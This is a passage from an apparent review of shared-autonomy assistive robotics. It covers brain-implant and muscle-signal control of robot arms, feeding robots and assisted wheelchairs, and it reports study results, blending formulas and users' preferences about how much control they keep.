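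A user's commands can also vary between hands and from day to day. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* describes a man who steered a robot by attempting wrist movements while sensors on his forearms picked up the remaining muscle signals. When each hand had five gestures, the software recognized about 91% correctly on the left but only 77% on the right, so the researchers reduced the right hand to three. He missed several cues the day after a sleepless night. The researchers typically retrained the software twice a day, most often because a sensor sleeve had shifted. Because the signals change this much, a rationality coefficient fitted in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

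Some impairments cause errors that a noisy-rational model doesn't account for. The software can manage tremor by averaging commands over a second or two, because the hand shakes in both directions. A hand that always pulls to one side is harder to deal with, because averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. In the two-goal example with a coefficient of 3, moving one unit straight towards B gives B a probability of 0.92. If the user's hand pulls 20° to the left, that probability falls to 0.77, and at 40° A becomes slightly more likely than B.

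Long practice with other equipment also affects how easily people adapt to a new control method. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, had 24 wheelchair users try a new way of controlling a robot arm with smart glasses. The two who already steered their wheelchairs with smart glasses and head movements had the least difficulty. Those used to operating a robot arm with an ordinary joystick struggled to apply their experience, even when they used a joystick in the study. The head movements made two people feel stressed and physically tense. A short session with students would probably reveal little of this.

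When a feeding robot takes control, an able-bodied volunteer can still push the fork away from their face, but someone who can't move their arms has to rely on the robot to stop. But volunteers compare the robot with feeding themselves, while many intended users compare it with being fed by someone else. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who normally need help to eat generally felt more independent and more in control with a feeding robot than with a caregiver. The same level of automation may therefore make these users feel more in control even if it makes able-bodied volunteers feel less in control.

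### Two people with brain implants

The clearest evidence that inferred assistance can help comes from two people who controlled a robot arm through electrodes in their brains, a 54-year-old woman with a degenerative condition and a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes the system, and *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports the fuller results. Both papers cover the same two people and some of the same sessions, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

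Both participants could command the hand to move in three dimensions and to open or close. To infer which of several objects a participant wanted, Muelling and colleagues used Dragan and Srinivasa's simplified rule, with straight-line distance as the cost function and equal starting probabilities. Each way of grasping an object had an imaginary cone 25 cm long, opening outwards from the object along a good line of approach. The robot started to help when the hand entered a cone. This kept it from pulling the hand into the back or top of an object that it could only grasp from the front.

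Inside the cone, the system blended the two commands, with this weight for the user's:

$$\text{user's weight} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-11.6D}}$$

$D$ is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the grasping position. The user and the robot have equal weight about 15 cm from the grasping position. The user's weight is 0.25 halfway down the cone, 0.02 a quarter of the way out from the grasping position, and 0.001 at the grasping position. It falls so steeply that this curve alone could trap someone at the wrong object. Muelling and colleagues therefore increased the user's weight when the two commands disagreed strongly. Downey and colleagues report that the man was able to move away from an object that the system had wrongly identified as his target.

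The robot also helped with the fingers. It kept the hand open, ignoring commands to close, until the hand was in position. After a grasp, it ignored brief commands to let go. The participants moved cubes from one side of a table to a box on the other, with up to two minutes for each attempt. The man also had to lift one of two cubes that stood 10 cm apart.

| Task | Success with help | Success without | Difficulty with help (1–10) | Difficulty without |
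|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, moving a cube | 78% | 22% | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Man, moving a cube | 46% | 0% | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Man, lifting one of two cubes | 92% | 46% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

In each condition, the woman made 36 attempts at her task and the man made 24 at each of his. The differences in success were highly significant (p < 0.001), but the tests treated each attempt as a data point, and only two people took part. The results show that the assistance worked for these two participants but are much weaker evidence of how often it would work for others. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions and did not tell the participants which one they were in. However, the participants recognized when the assistance was active, so their difficulty ratings may partly reflect their expectations of it.

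Most of the benefit came from steadying the robot hand near the cube. In the woman's successful attempts, the hand typically travelled 0.70 m before the first grasp when she had help and 2.04 m when she didn't. Once she was carrying the cube, the difference was small and not significant. Without help, both participants often knocked the cube away or hovered beside it, unable to hold the hand still.

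It is harder to say how much the inference contributed. The man lifted the wrong cube in only one of his 24 assisted attempts. In an earlier test by Muelling and colleagues, he lifted the right one of two blocks in 32 of 36 attempts, and only one of the four failures came from a wrong guess. But the robot knew the shapes of both objects, the objects stood at least 10 cm apart, and strong help began only near one of them. The guesses were good enough for this simple scene, but the nearest-object method might have done as well as the noisy-rational model.

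In another of their tests, the woman moved a block across the table as many times as she could in two minutes. The camera caused more trouble than the goal inference. In the first session, she made 15 transfers in three runs with help and 12 in three runs without it. The difference was small because the robot's arm sometimes hid the block from the camera. For the next session, the researchers asked her to wait until the camera had found the block, and they filtered out brief signals to let go. She then made 11 transfers in two runs with help and one in two runs without it.

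These two people also show why the right amount of help can change. The woman had once controlled up to ten movements of the arm, but by the time of this study, 31 months after her operation, her signals had deteriorated and she could control only four, unreliably. The man's electrodes were not in the motor cortex, where they would normally go for this purpose. Downey and colleagues suggest enlarging the cone or automating the whole grasp for people with even weaker signals, but warn that this would make the arm less useful for new tasks.

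Neither participant complained that the help interfered with what they were trying to do. But the researchers did not ask whether the participants preferred having the help or felt in control, and a person can find a task easier with help and still not want it.

### Three weeks of clicking or steering

Kim and colleagues did measure satisfaction, but their robot didn't have to infer the user's goal. The robot, UCF-MANUS, is a commercial six-joint arm to which they added a camera and touch sensors. Ten people with spinal cord injuries, on average almost 17 years after the injury, used it once a week for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to an autonomous or a manual group. People in the autonomous group clicked on an object in the camera image, and the robot fetched it. People in the manual group controlled every movement and rotation of the gripper themselves.

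The tasks involved six household objects on two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. The autonomous group finished faster and with fewer clicks, and its performance varied less than the manual group's. The manual group needed significantly more time and more clicks for the low shelf. The gripper blocked their view of the object, and several people confused turning the gripper sideways with twisting it. Shelf height made no significant difference to the autonomous group.

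Kim and colleagues expected the faster group to be more satisfied. They used a questionnaire on how a device affects a person's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem, with scores from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00. Both scores are high, and the autonomous group scored higher on self-esteem.

The researchers say that the manual users were more satisfied, but they report no significance test. If there were five people in each group, a gap this small would occur by chance more than half the time even if both modes were equally satisfying. The result counts against the idea that a faster mode automatically satisfies people more, but it is very weak evidence that people are happier steering for themselves.

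In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was −0.30 and not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the robot's. This is plausible, since someone who has to click on a cup twice can see that the robot has failed. But with about five people in each group, the two correlations don't differ significantly.

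No participant used both modes, so the study can't show which one they would have chosen. In interviews, participants said that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but also that they were satisfied with being in charge during manual operation. Dragan and Srinivasa explain this team's finding by saying that the two modes took about equally long, but in the 2010 study the autonomous mode was faster.

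The team's longer 2012 article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, found significantly higher satisfaction in the manual group, according to Goldau and colleagues. That would be stronger evidence, though it comes from the same team and the same kind of comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the robot in that study made no errors, so the study can't show how people weigh autonomy against the risk of mistakes.

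### Which decisions would people hand over?

In a laboratory study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a fork held by a JACO arm. The researchers deliberately introduced errors. In every version, participants told the robot which piece they wanted, and the robot did all the moving. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how much people want to decide, but it doesn't test how well a robot can infer a goal.

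In the low-autonomy version, the user also chose the angle at which the fork entered the food, the angle at which it approached the mouth, and when it approached. Each of three partially autonomous versions took over one of these decisions. Participants had no clear preference for partial over low autonomy, and none of the differences between the versions was significant. They also did not feel that the partial versions took less effort. This may be because users still had to wait for the next question when only one of the three decisions was automated. One man with very little movement said he "didn't like having it do step by step". He wanted to give one command, control the robot's speed, and leave the rest to the robot.

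The sample was small, and the comparison favoured low autonomy because the researchers staged errors only in the autonomous versions. They assumed that users would choose well and tuned the system so that any angle a user picked would work, but at home people can choose bad angles too.

Participants tended to rate a version lower after seeing it fail, though not significantly. On average, they said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These limits are generous, but the robot in the experiment always recovered after one try. No participant noticed the third kind of error, a five-second delay before the fork approached. One participant suggested that the robot should work autonomously until something goes wrong and then ask what to do.

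The six people with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the four with milder ones (p < 0.03). Similarly, in the customization experiment by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, only the group with spinal cord injuries increased its assistance for the second task. Both results come from very small groups, but they suggest that tests with able-bodied volunteers may underestimate how much help the intended users want.

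Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the feeding robot. They also gave lower ratings when errors occurred, but the differences were again not significant. Watching someone else use the robot is a poor substitute for being fed by it, and all eight saw the videos in the same order.

A related experiment with the same ten people shows that giving the robot commands can disrupt a shared meal. When they ate alone, they preferred voice commands to a web page (p < 0.001). When they ate with a caregiver, they rated the web page higher on most questions, and one person complained that speaking to the robot interrupted the conversation. A robot that inferred which bite the person wanted from their other behaviour would avoid this problem, if it guessed well enough.

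### Suggestions instead of guesses

In the study by Goldau and colleagues, wheelchair users at a trade fair in Düsseldorf controlled a Kinova arm in front of a shelf with four boxes. The robot suggested a direction of movement without being told which box the user wanted, using hand-written rules and the known positions of the boxes. The suggestion appeared as an arrow in the smart glasses, and the user could move the arm along it or switch to another suggestion. The software reduced the number of directions to choose from, but the user's choices decided where the arm went, rather than a probability for each box.

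Sixteen people controlled the arm with head movements and eight with a joystick, depending on what they could use. Sixteen also tried large buttons. All participants completed the task, and the researchers recorded 81 trials after the training runs. They analysed times and switches for 69 of these, leaving out trials with interruptions or major complications. Nobody tried ordinary manual control, so the study shows people could learn the method quickly but not that they did better with it.

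According to their comments, participants often did not know what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially when the movement was curved or involved a rotation. Some distrusted the suggestions or missed the one they needed, and some wanted the option to switch to manual control. They also wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. Most people who tried the buttons preferred them to their original device because the buttons were more familiar and easier to use.

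At the end, participants rated how much automation they would like, from 0 for complete manual control to 10 for complete autonomy. The most common answer was 5, most others were lower, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants wanted to stay independent of technical devices, although they agreed that some automation would be useful or even necessary.

This may not conflict with the wishes of the man who wanted the feeding robot to do everything after one command, because he still expected to choose the food. "Complete autonomy" on a ten-point scale may suggest a robot that makes that choice as well, and the able-bodied participants in the fork experiment by Javdani and colleagues objected to a robot choosing for them. It would be useful to ask people separately how much of the deciding and how much of the moving they want to give up.

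### Twelve days at home

The man who controlled a robot with his forearm muscles was 39, had been paralysed for 19 years, and used the robot at home for 12 days. The first five days were for training and adjustments, and the researchers then kept the controls fixed for a week. The second participant in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* took part only in tests of gesture recognition, so the results on assistance come from one user.

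The robot was small, with wheels and a single arm. He told it by voice which object or room he wanted, and it added its own movements to his. When navigating to a room, it followed a planned route only while he gave a command to go forwards or turn, so he could stop it by relaxing his wrists, without having to recognize an error and find the right command to correct it. If he turned against the route, his command replaced the robot's, and a command to go backwards overrode the plan completely.

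The assistance helped most when the robot had to travel. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds without assistance and an average of 517 seconds with it, 30% less. But this compares one unassisted trial with two assisted ones. If the unassisted trial came earlier in the week, practice may account for part of the gain, since the participant was also getting about 33 seconds faster each day at drinking from a cup without assistance.

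For nearby objects, he was sometimes just as fast on his own. Three camera views let him line up the gripper by eye, so there was less for the robot to improve. In one trial, the software mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which contributed to a 75-second delay. With help lining up the arm, his times for the cup task varied less from trial to trial and fell by about 55 seconds a day. The researchers introduced this help only on the fourth day of the final week, so that trend is based on very few days.

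By the last day, the participant was faster with assistance than without it and rated it more usable, with a similar workload. The advantage was less clear earlier in the week. A one-hour laboratory session might not have shown the benefit, because he needed time to learn what the robot's camera could recognize.

### Ten meals and many small errors

Nanavati and colleagues tested their feeding robot first with six people in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room, and then for five days in the home of one of them. He had helped design the robot and is an author of the paper, so he may have been more patient with it than other users would be. The user tapped on a bite in a camera image, the robot outlined the likely matches, and the user confirmed one. As in the earlier feeding study, the robot did not have to infer the choice from steering.

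Typical times per bite in these meals ranged from 1 minute to almost 2 and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. In the one meal for which the paper gives a detailed breakdown, most of the time went to picking up the food and moving it to the mouth rather than to choosing a bite explicitly. Better inference of which bite the person wanted would therefore have saved little time there. It might save more for people who control a device with their mouth or voice, since they could not give commands while chewing.

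All six meals had problems, such as a missed bite or a mistaken tap. The users resolved 47 of the 71 problems themselves, and the researchers had to step in for the other 24. Twenty-two of the 47 came from one meal in which pop-ups kept covering the app. The share of problems that users resolved varied widely, from 8 of 9 in one meal to 2 of 12 in another.

At home, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only five of the ten meals. It sometimes could not plan a path to the plate, and a damaged camera mount made the fork land off-centre. To work around this, the user let the robot bring the fork over the food, then paused it and steered the rest of the way himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had just kept trying.

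The most serious errors involved his face. In some lighting, the robot detected faces so unreliably that he didn't want it to approach his eyes on its own. Steering the fork to his mouth himself took many separate commands, and an override that takes as much steering as the original task is of little use to someone who needs help with steering. He made it usable by finding a resting position for the arm from which a single joint could swing the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one button. The researchers had not planned this use of the settings.

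An occupational therapist judged that over the five days he went from depending on others at meals to needing only supervision. He said of eating with the robot, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated." In the campus study, a man who could already feed himself with his own technique gave the robot the lowest usability grade, though he thought it would help people without one.

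Even the home user wanted the robot only for some meals. He enjoyed it at dinner and while watching television, but at breakfast he felt he should be working, which he couldn't do while paying attention to the arm. He also expected its future use to depend on his caregivers, who had to prepare food the fork could pick up and would have to set up the robot. He said that if that took too long, they would offer to feed him themselves, which he thought would be reasonable.

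## What have studies of assisted wheelchairs found?

Unlike a feeding robot, an assisted wheelchair moves the user. If it misjudges a doorway, it can hit someone nearby or injure the rider, whose feet or elbows may stick out beyond the frame. Ordinary powered wheelchairs are already risky. *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* (Carlson and Demiris, 2012) cites a report that more than 10% of users had an accident within four months of getting one.

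A wheelchair user's goals are also harder to list than an arm user's. Someone using a robot arm usually wants an object, but a wheelchair user may be heading for a desk, going through a doorway or following a friend down a corridor. However, a wheelchair can avoid walls without knowing where its user is going. Avoiding obstacles helps an arm less, because the arm has to touch the object it reaches for.

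If a wheelchair's obstacle avoidance always stops it 30 cm from a table, its user can't eat there. Carlson and Demiris mention an older obstacle-avoidance method that needed at least 18 cm of clearance to get a wheelchair through a gap 70% of the time.

### Three doorways and a joystick

In *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance*, Carlson and Demiris complain that autonomous wheelchairs treat people as cargo when they want to drive. Their own system therefore leaves much of the steering to the user. For the 2012 experiment, they gave the software the positions of three doorways, and it calculated a confidence for each:

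$$C = e^{-d}\; e^{-2\,|\Delta\theta|/\pi}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the doorway and $\Delta\theta$ is the angle, in radians, between the way the chair is facing and the direction of the doorway. The software doesn't help the user steer towards a doorway if its confidence is below 0.2. If $d$ is in metres, the confidence reaches 0.2 at 1.6 m when the chair is facing the doorway, and at about 0.6 m when the chair is driving past it at right angles. The three confidences don't have to add up to 1, so the software can conclude that the user wants none of the doorways.

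Above 0.2, the software plans a path that lines the chair up with the likeliest doorway and combines the two commands:

$$\text{command} = G\,[\,C \times \text{robot's command} + (1-C) \times \text{user's command}\,]$$

This is policy blending with an extra factor, $G$, which depends on how far the user pushes the joystick and how closely the push follows the planned path. $G$ is 1 for a full push along the path and 0.5 for a full push 60° away from it. At right angles to the path, $G$ is zero and the chair stops. The user can also reverse until the confidence falls below 0.2, at which point they regain full control.

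The confidence depends on the chair's position and heading, not on the joystick, so when the chair turns towards the goal it has guessed, its confidence in that goal rises. Javdani and colleagues tried to avoid this feedback. But $G$ limits the harm, because the chair can't carry people through a doorway while they steer away from it.

A separate part of the software avoids obstacles. It calculates the area the chair would cover in the next tenth of a second, adds a margin that grows with speed, and compares the result with a laser scan. If the chair would hit something, the software searches for the nearest safe direction, up to 45° to either side of the joystick's direction. This search does not use the predicted doorway.

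### Driving while playing a game

Twenty-one able-bodied volunteers drove the chair around an office and through the three doorways, the narrowest of which left only 10 cm of total clearance. They steered with the right hand and used the left to play a reaction game on a tablet, pressing the button that matched whichever part of the screen lit up. The game imitated everyday demands on a driver's attention, such as looking for items on shop shelves. Unlike in the *CoNav Chair* study, about half the volunteers drove with assistance first, so practice favoured neither mode.

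A woman with arthritis and a chronic pain condition followed the same procedure. She normally used a manual wheelchair but used a powered one for longer trips.

| Outcome | 21 able-bodied drivers | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without assistance | 76% of drivers had at least one | Two |
| Collisions with assistance | One in total | None |
| Reaction time in doorways | 706 ms without, 521 ms with | 860 ms without, 583 ms with |
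| Reaction time elsewhere | 531 ms without, 470 ms with | 1,032 ms without, 541 ms with |
| Sideways spread of gaze | 16% smaller with assistance | 41% smaller |
| Jerkiness of joystick input | 23% lower with assistance | 34% lower |

The only collision with assistance on happened because a broken bearing stopped a front wheel from steering. The reduction in collisions is large enough to be convincing even with 21 participants. But the participants were novices playing a game the researchers chose to distract them, so the benefit would probably be smaller for experienced drivers who watch where they are going.

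Assistance added an average of 3.7 seconds to a lap that took 32.6 seconds without it. Only three people were faster with assistance, and this was because head-on collisions had forced them to reverse when they drove without it. The able-bodied drivers' reactions showed a barely significant improvement in doorways (p = 0.045) and no significant improvement elsewhere. These drivers also pressed fewer wrong buttons with assistance.

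In the questionnaire, people said they had to concentrate harder without assistance (p = 0.003). Their answers about whether the chair was easy to manoeuvre, felt natural or behaved as expected did not differ significantly between the two modes. The assistance apparently freed some of their attention without making the chair feel very different, although a moderate dislike could easily go undetected in five-point ratings from 21 people.

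The wheelchair user found the chair easier to manoeuvre with help, which she had not expected. The help let her get close enough to a water cooler to pour herself a drink. She felt that the chair sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision, and she noticed that it could not detect overhanging tabletops. The laser misses them because it scans a single horizontal plane. This makes the narrower gaze risky as well as helpful, because a driver who has learned to leave obstacles to the chair may be looking at the tablet when the chair approaches one it cannot detect.

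### Mixing goals instead of motor commands

Suppose a user approaching a doorway commands a right turn of 40° per second. The robot's planner detects someone standing by the door and commands a left turn of 10° per second. If the software, for safety, gives the user's command a weight of only 0.1 and the planner's a weight of 0.9, the chair turns left at 5° per second. The user is pushing right, so their command seems to have no effect.

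Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, combine the two inputs earlier, when the software chooses where to go next. The user steers a point 2 m from the chair. Holding the joystick to the right swings the point further right, and the software corrects for the chair's rotation so that the point keeps its direction in the room. If the point lands on an obstacle, the software moves it to free space nearby. It also considers recent steering so that the point doesn't jump around. A path planner then drives the chair towards the point.

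The user now decides roughly where to go, and the robot plans the route. If turning right immediately is unsafe, the planner can still use the push to the right to find a safe route on that side, so the user sees a response to every command, even in a tight space. The method also avoids Trautman's objection to blending, because it doesn't average two routes.

Twenty students new to the system drove a simulated wheelchair with a game controller. The study compared goal mixing with a blending method by Urdiales and colleagues that weights motor commands partly by safety. Half the students started with each method. The researchers drew a path on the virtual floor, without giving it to either system, and asked the students to follow it as closely as possible. They measured responsiveness by the greatest distance the chair strayed from this path, so one large detour could determine the score.

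When the doorway was clear, the two methods performed about equally well. When two pedestrians stood near it, the students stayed significantly closer to the path with goal mixing than with blending, spent less of the time steering and finished faster (p ≤ 0.05). With goal mixing, they had to reverse 0.12 times on average, compared with 2.29 with blending, and the chair did not hit anything. Almost all of them failed to get through the doorway on the first attempt with blending.

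On average, the students agreed that they preferred the goal-mixing chair and that it went where they intended, responded to their commands and would not collide. They disagreed that the blending chair was responsive, and they were neutral about its safety and how well it followed their intentions.

All the students who reversed while using goal mixing had used blending first and got stuck. They said they had stepped in early to prevent another failure. They were still steering as if they were using blending, which is the kind of adaptation Aronson and Short describe.

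The comparison is limited because nobody was sitting in the chair, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. The path also turned sharply just in front of the doorway, which the blending system rated as unsafe, so a less cautious version might have done better. Urdiales and colleagues had tested their approach with 30 hospital patients who had physical and cognitive impairments, and it evened out differences in how well they drove. Even if a system overrules capable students too often, it may suit people who regularly steer into walls.

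Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that goal mixing still requires a lot of steering. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the steering by letting the robot follow a complete path to a known destination and replan when the user's commands suggest a detour. Ten people drove a real robot remotely, using a monitor, and spent 60.4% less time giving commands than with direct control. But the time was only 10.1% lower than with a simpler form of shared control, which implies that the simpler system had already cut it by about 56%. Most of the saving therefore didn't depend on the new prediction method. Because the users watched a screen, the experiment didn't test how it feels to ride in a vehicle that changes its own route.

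Another group of systems filters the user's commands and rejects or replaces those that conflict with the robot's. Jiang and colleagues place Erdogan and Argall's 2017 wheelchair study, *The effect of robotic wheelchair control paradigm and interface on user performance, effort and preference*, in this group. They object that such systems limit responsiveness by ignoring some of the user's actions. Argall (2016) argues that user acceptance, rather than measured performance, should determine how control is shared. By that standard, the students' complaints about the blending chair matter at least as much as their slower times.

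### What care-home residents wanted

Someone who can't drive safely alone may care less about responsiveness. Viswanathan, Bell and colleagues (2014) asked people in this position in *A Wizard-of-Oz Intelligent Wheelchair Study with Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults*. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person plays the part of the software. Here, a researcher did so with a wireless joystick. The researchers told participants about this, but several participants still talked as if the chair were acting by itself.

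The ten participants, aged 62 to 98, lived in three care homes in British Columbia and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Care staff had already refused powered wheelchairs to five of them. Over five sessions, each person drove along a hallway, used a lift, docked at a table, parked backwards and steered through an obstacle course. They tried three modes in each situation:

- Basic safety slowed the chair within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped it within 30 cm.
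- Steering correction turned the chair away from obstacles without stopping it, and a voice announced turns when the person was off the route.
- Automatic mode drove the whole way, and the person could only tell it to stop.

The participants ranked the modes after each situation, which gave 50 rankings for each pair.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
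|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Steering correction was significantly more popular than either alternative (p < 0.05), though the 50 rankings came from only ten people. Automatic mode tended to do best in the hallway, a long, repetitive drive. At the table, people tended to prefer basic safety to automatic mode. Some waved their hands or shouted "stop!" as the automatic chair approached the table, even though it was moving slowly.

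People differed in how much help they wanted from the chair. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the chair to drive when his symptoms made movement difficult, but wanted to drive himself at other times. One woman would have used automatic mode all day. Another wanted the chair to go where she chose, even if she was wrong, as long as nobody got hurt. The most experienced driver thought the assistance made no difference. One woman often fell asleep in automatic mode and worried that she would forget how to drive.

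Preferences also changed with practice. One woman who thought she was a bad driver preferred automatic mode after her first session. Later she preferred the modes that let her do some of the steering, apparently because the safety features had given her confidence. A study with a single session would have recorded only her first preference.

These results probably overstate how well the automatic mode would work, because a skilled person was driving and knew the destination, whereas real software would sometimes choose the wrong one. The study also had no unassisted mode, since that would have been dangerous for many of the participants. Evidence from this group is scarce. *Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults*, an earlier review by researchers in this field, identified only four intelligent or modified powered wheelchairs that had been tested with them.

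### What does knowing the goal add?

Carlson and Demiris used doorway prediction and obstacle avoidance together, so their experiment can't show which prevented the collisions. It was probably obstacle avoidance, because it turns the chair away from anything the laser detects, whichever doorway the driver wants. Prediction may have mattered more for lining the chair up with the narrowest doorway, where obstacle avoidance alone might have left the driver stuck in front of the door frame. To find out, researchers would have to test each kind of help separately with the same drivers.

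In an earlier study, *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction reduces the need for dexterity* (2008), the same researchers found that people made fewer corrective joystick movements in doorways when they had help. But in *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* (2009), eye tracking contradicted their prediction that assisted drivers would need less visual attention. The improvement in gaze appeared in the 2012 experiment, after they had added the obstacle avoidance described above, which they suggest made people more comfortable with the chair.

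Guidance along a path may therefore make the user's steering steadier, while protection from collisions may let the user look away. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on comparing experiments that differed in other ways. The 2008 paper also warns that assistance could weaken users' own abilities, the same worry the care-home resident had about forgetting how to drive.

The goal-mixing experiment separates the effects better, because both systems avoided obstacles and neither predicted a final destination. The difference between them came from how the software used the student's steering to decide where to go over the next two metres. For a capable driver in a crowded space, inferring where they want to go over this short range may be more useful than guessing which room they want.

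A wheelchair can use a known destination to help people who cannot drive at all, but it doesn't have to infer that destination. In 2008, Zeng and colleagues tested a wheelchair with five people with cerebral palsy or a brain injury, none of whom had been able to drive a powered wheelchair independently. The user picked a route on a map, then steered while the chair pulled gently towards that route. All five could drive it. The result is encouraging, but five people are too few to tell us much about how many others would succeed.

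The care-home residents' destinations would be especially difficult to infer from their steering. A person with memory loss may be steering efficiently towards the wrong place or may have changed their mind, and the joystick input would look the same in either case. One man in the care-home study became frustrated when the voice told him to turn round, because he didn't want to go back that way.

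Docking at a table is the clearest case where obstacle avoidance depends on the user's goal. The chair has to let users approach a table where they want to eat but keep them away from one they want to pass. In the care-home study, the operator knew which the user intended. Software that had to infer this could get it wrong and leave users too far from the table to eat, or push their knees into the edge of one they meant to drive past.

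## Why do some users resist help that makes them faster, and does showing the robot's guess change this?

In the grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people finished faster with hindsight optimization but felt less in control and leaned towards the slower method. Asking people which system they liked doesn't show why, because they can have several reasons for turning down a faster robot. Questionnaires often make those reasons hard to tell apart by combining preference, trust, perceived control and sense of agency, which can change separately.

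### Preference, trust, control and agency

Researchers can measure preference by collecting ratings and rankings, and also by letting people set the amount of help themselves and recording what they choose. They can study trust in both ways, by asking people how willing they are to rely on the robot and by timing how long they keep their hands off the joystick, which shows how much they let the robot do.

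Perceived control and sense of agency are hard to tell apart. Perceived control is the belief that one's commands determine what the robot does. Sense of agency also involves experiencing the movement as one's own. A user holding a stop button knows they can halt the robot, but may not feel that they are moving it.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured agency by asking people to rate four statements about whether the arm seemed to obey their will, whether they felt they were controlling it, whether it moved as they intended, and whether they felt they were causing the movement. The answers were consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). This makes the average score reliable, but it can't show whether someone felt in control without feeling that they caused the movement.

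*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measured sense of agency with six items, one of them about how predictable the outcomes would be. An unpredictable robot therefore lowers the score partly by definition, so the score is a poor test of whether unpredictability makes people feel less agency.

Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A person acts, something moves after a short delay, and the person estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when they caused the movement. According to Collier and colleagues, this captures the feeling of agency, while a questionnaire captures a more deliberate judgement. Binding is hard to use with a joystick that someone pushes continuously, because there is no single delay to estimate. Yang and colleagues say recent work questions whether such indirect measures predict how people get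 on with a system.

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human autonomy and agency with robots, where autonomy means acting willingly and in line with one's own values. Research on agency mainly used intentional binding, research on autonomy used questionnaires, and little work connected the two concepts. The review leaves open whether people need a sense of agency to feel autonomous. For example, someone who gladly lets a robot take over a tiring movement might feel little agency and still feel autonomous. The review excluded robots that need a human operator, so it provides no direct evidence about shared control.

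### More help, less agency

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people, most of them under 31, through a university research centre. The participants used a three-axis joystick to move a Kinova arm to a small can. The researchers had set the can as the target in the software, so the robot did not have to guess the goal. The software calculated a straight line to a position in front of the can and blended that direction with the user's. The robot's direction had a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 in the blend, and participants did not know which.

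The assistance changed only the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped whenever the user stopped pushing, even when the robot's weight was 1.

Ratings on all four agency statements nevertheless fell as the robot's weight rose (p < 10⁻⁹ for each). The drop was significant on every statement when the weight rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75, but not when it rose from 0 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 1, so a little help may barely reduce the user's agency. People usually noticed a difference of 0.2 between two weights, but most judged weights 0.1 apart to be the same.

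The procedure may have exaggerated the effect by drawing participants' attention to the robot's contribution. They made the attempts in pairs, and after each pair they judged which attempt had involved more assistance, then rated their agency for the second. Someone thinking only about the can might have noticed the assistance less.

Agency was also higher when the path was longer (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robot always aimed along a straight line, so giving it more weight shortened the path almost automatically while also lowering agency. The 120 data points also came from only 24 people. The paper measures performance only by path length, so it doesn't show how much time people saved when they had less agency. In some attempts with strong assistance,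 the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score stayed above neutral.

### Can software detect a loss of agency?

Nobody can fill in a questionnaire while steering a fork. Collier and colleagues propose a substitute that software could calculate during the movement, the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction in which the arm moves:

$$\theta_d = \text{angle between } u \text{ and } (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\, a$$

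Here $u$ is the user's command, $a$ is the robot's command and α is the robot's weight. Suppose the user pushes straight ahead and the robot would move 60° to the right at the same speed. The combined motion is 14° to the right of the user's command when α is 0.25, 30° when it is 0.5, 46° when it is 0.75 and 60° when it is 1. If the user and the robot choose the same direction, the angle is zero for any weight.

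The idea comes from the comparator model, in which people compare the result they expect from an action with what happens, and feel less agency when they notice a mismatch. In the experiment, the larger angles went with low agency scores. But a higher robot weight tends to both increase the angle and lower agency, so this pattern doesn't show that the angle itself matters. Collier and colleagues think the angle reflects the feeling of agency rather than the judgement of it, but they compared it only with a questionnaire, which they say measures the judgement.

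The angle might still be useful as a warning that the robot is departing too far from the user's commands. It would be a bad measure to minimize on its own, because direct teleoperation always has an angle of zero.

### What people choose when they can choose

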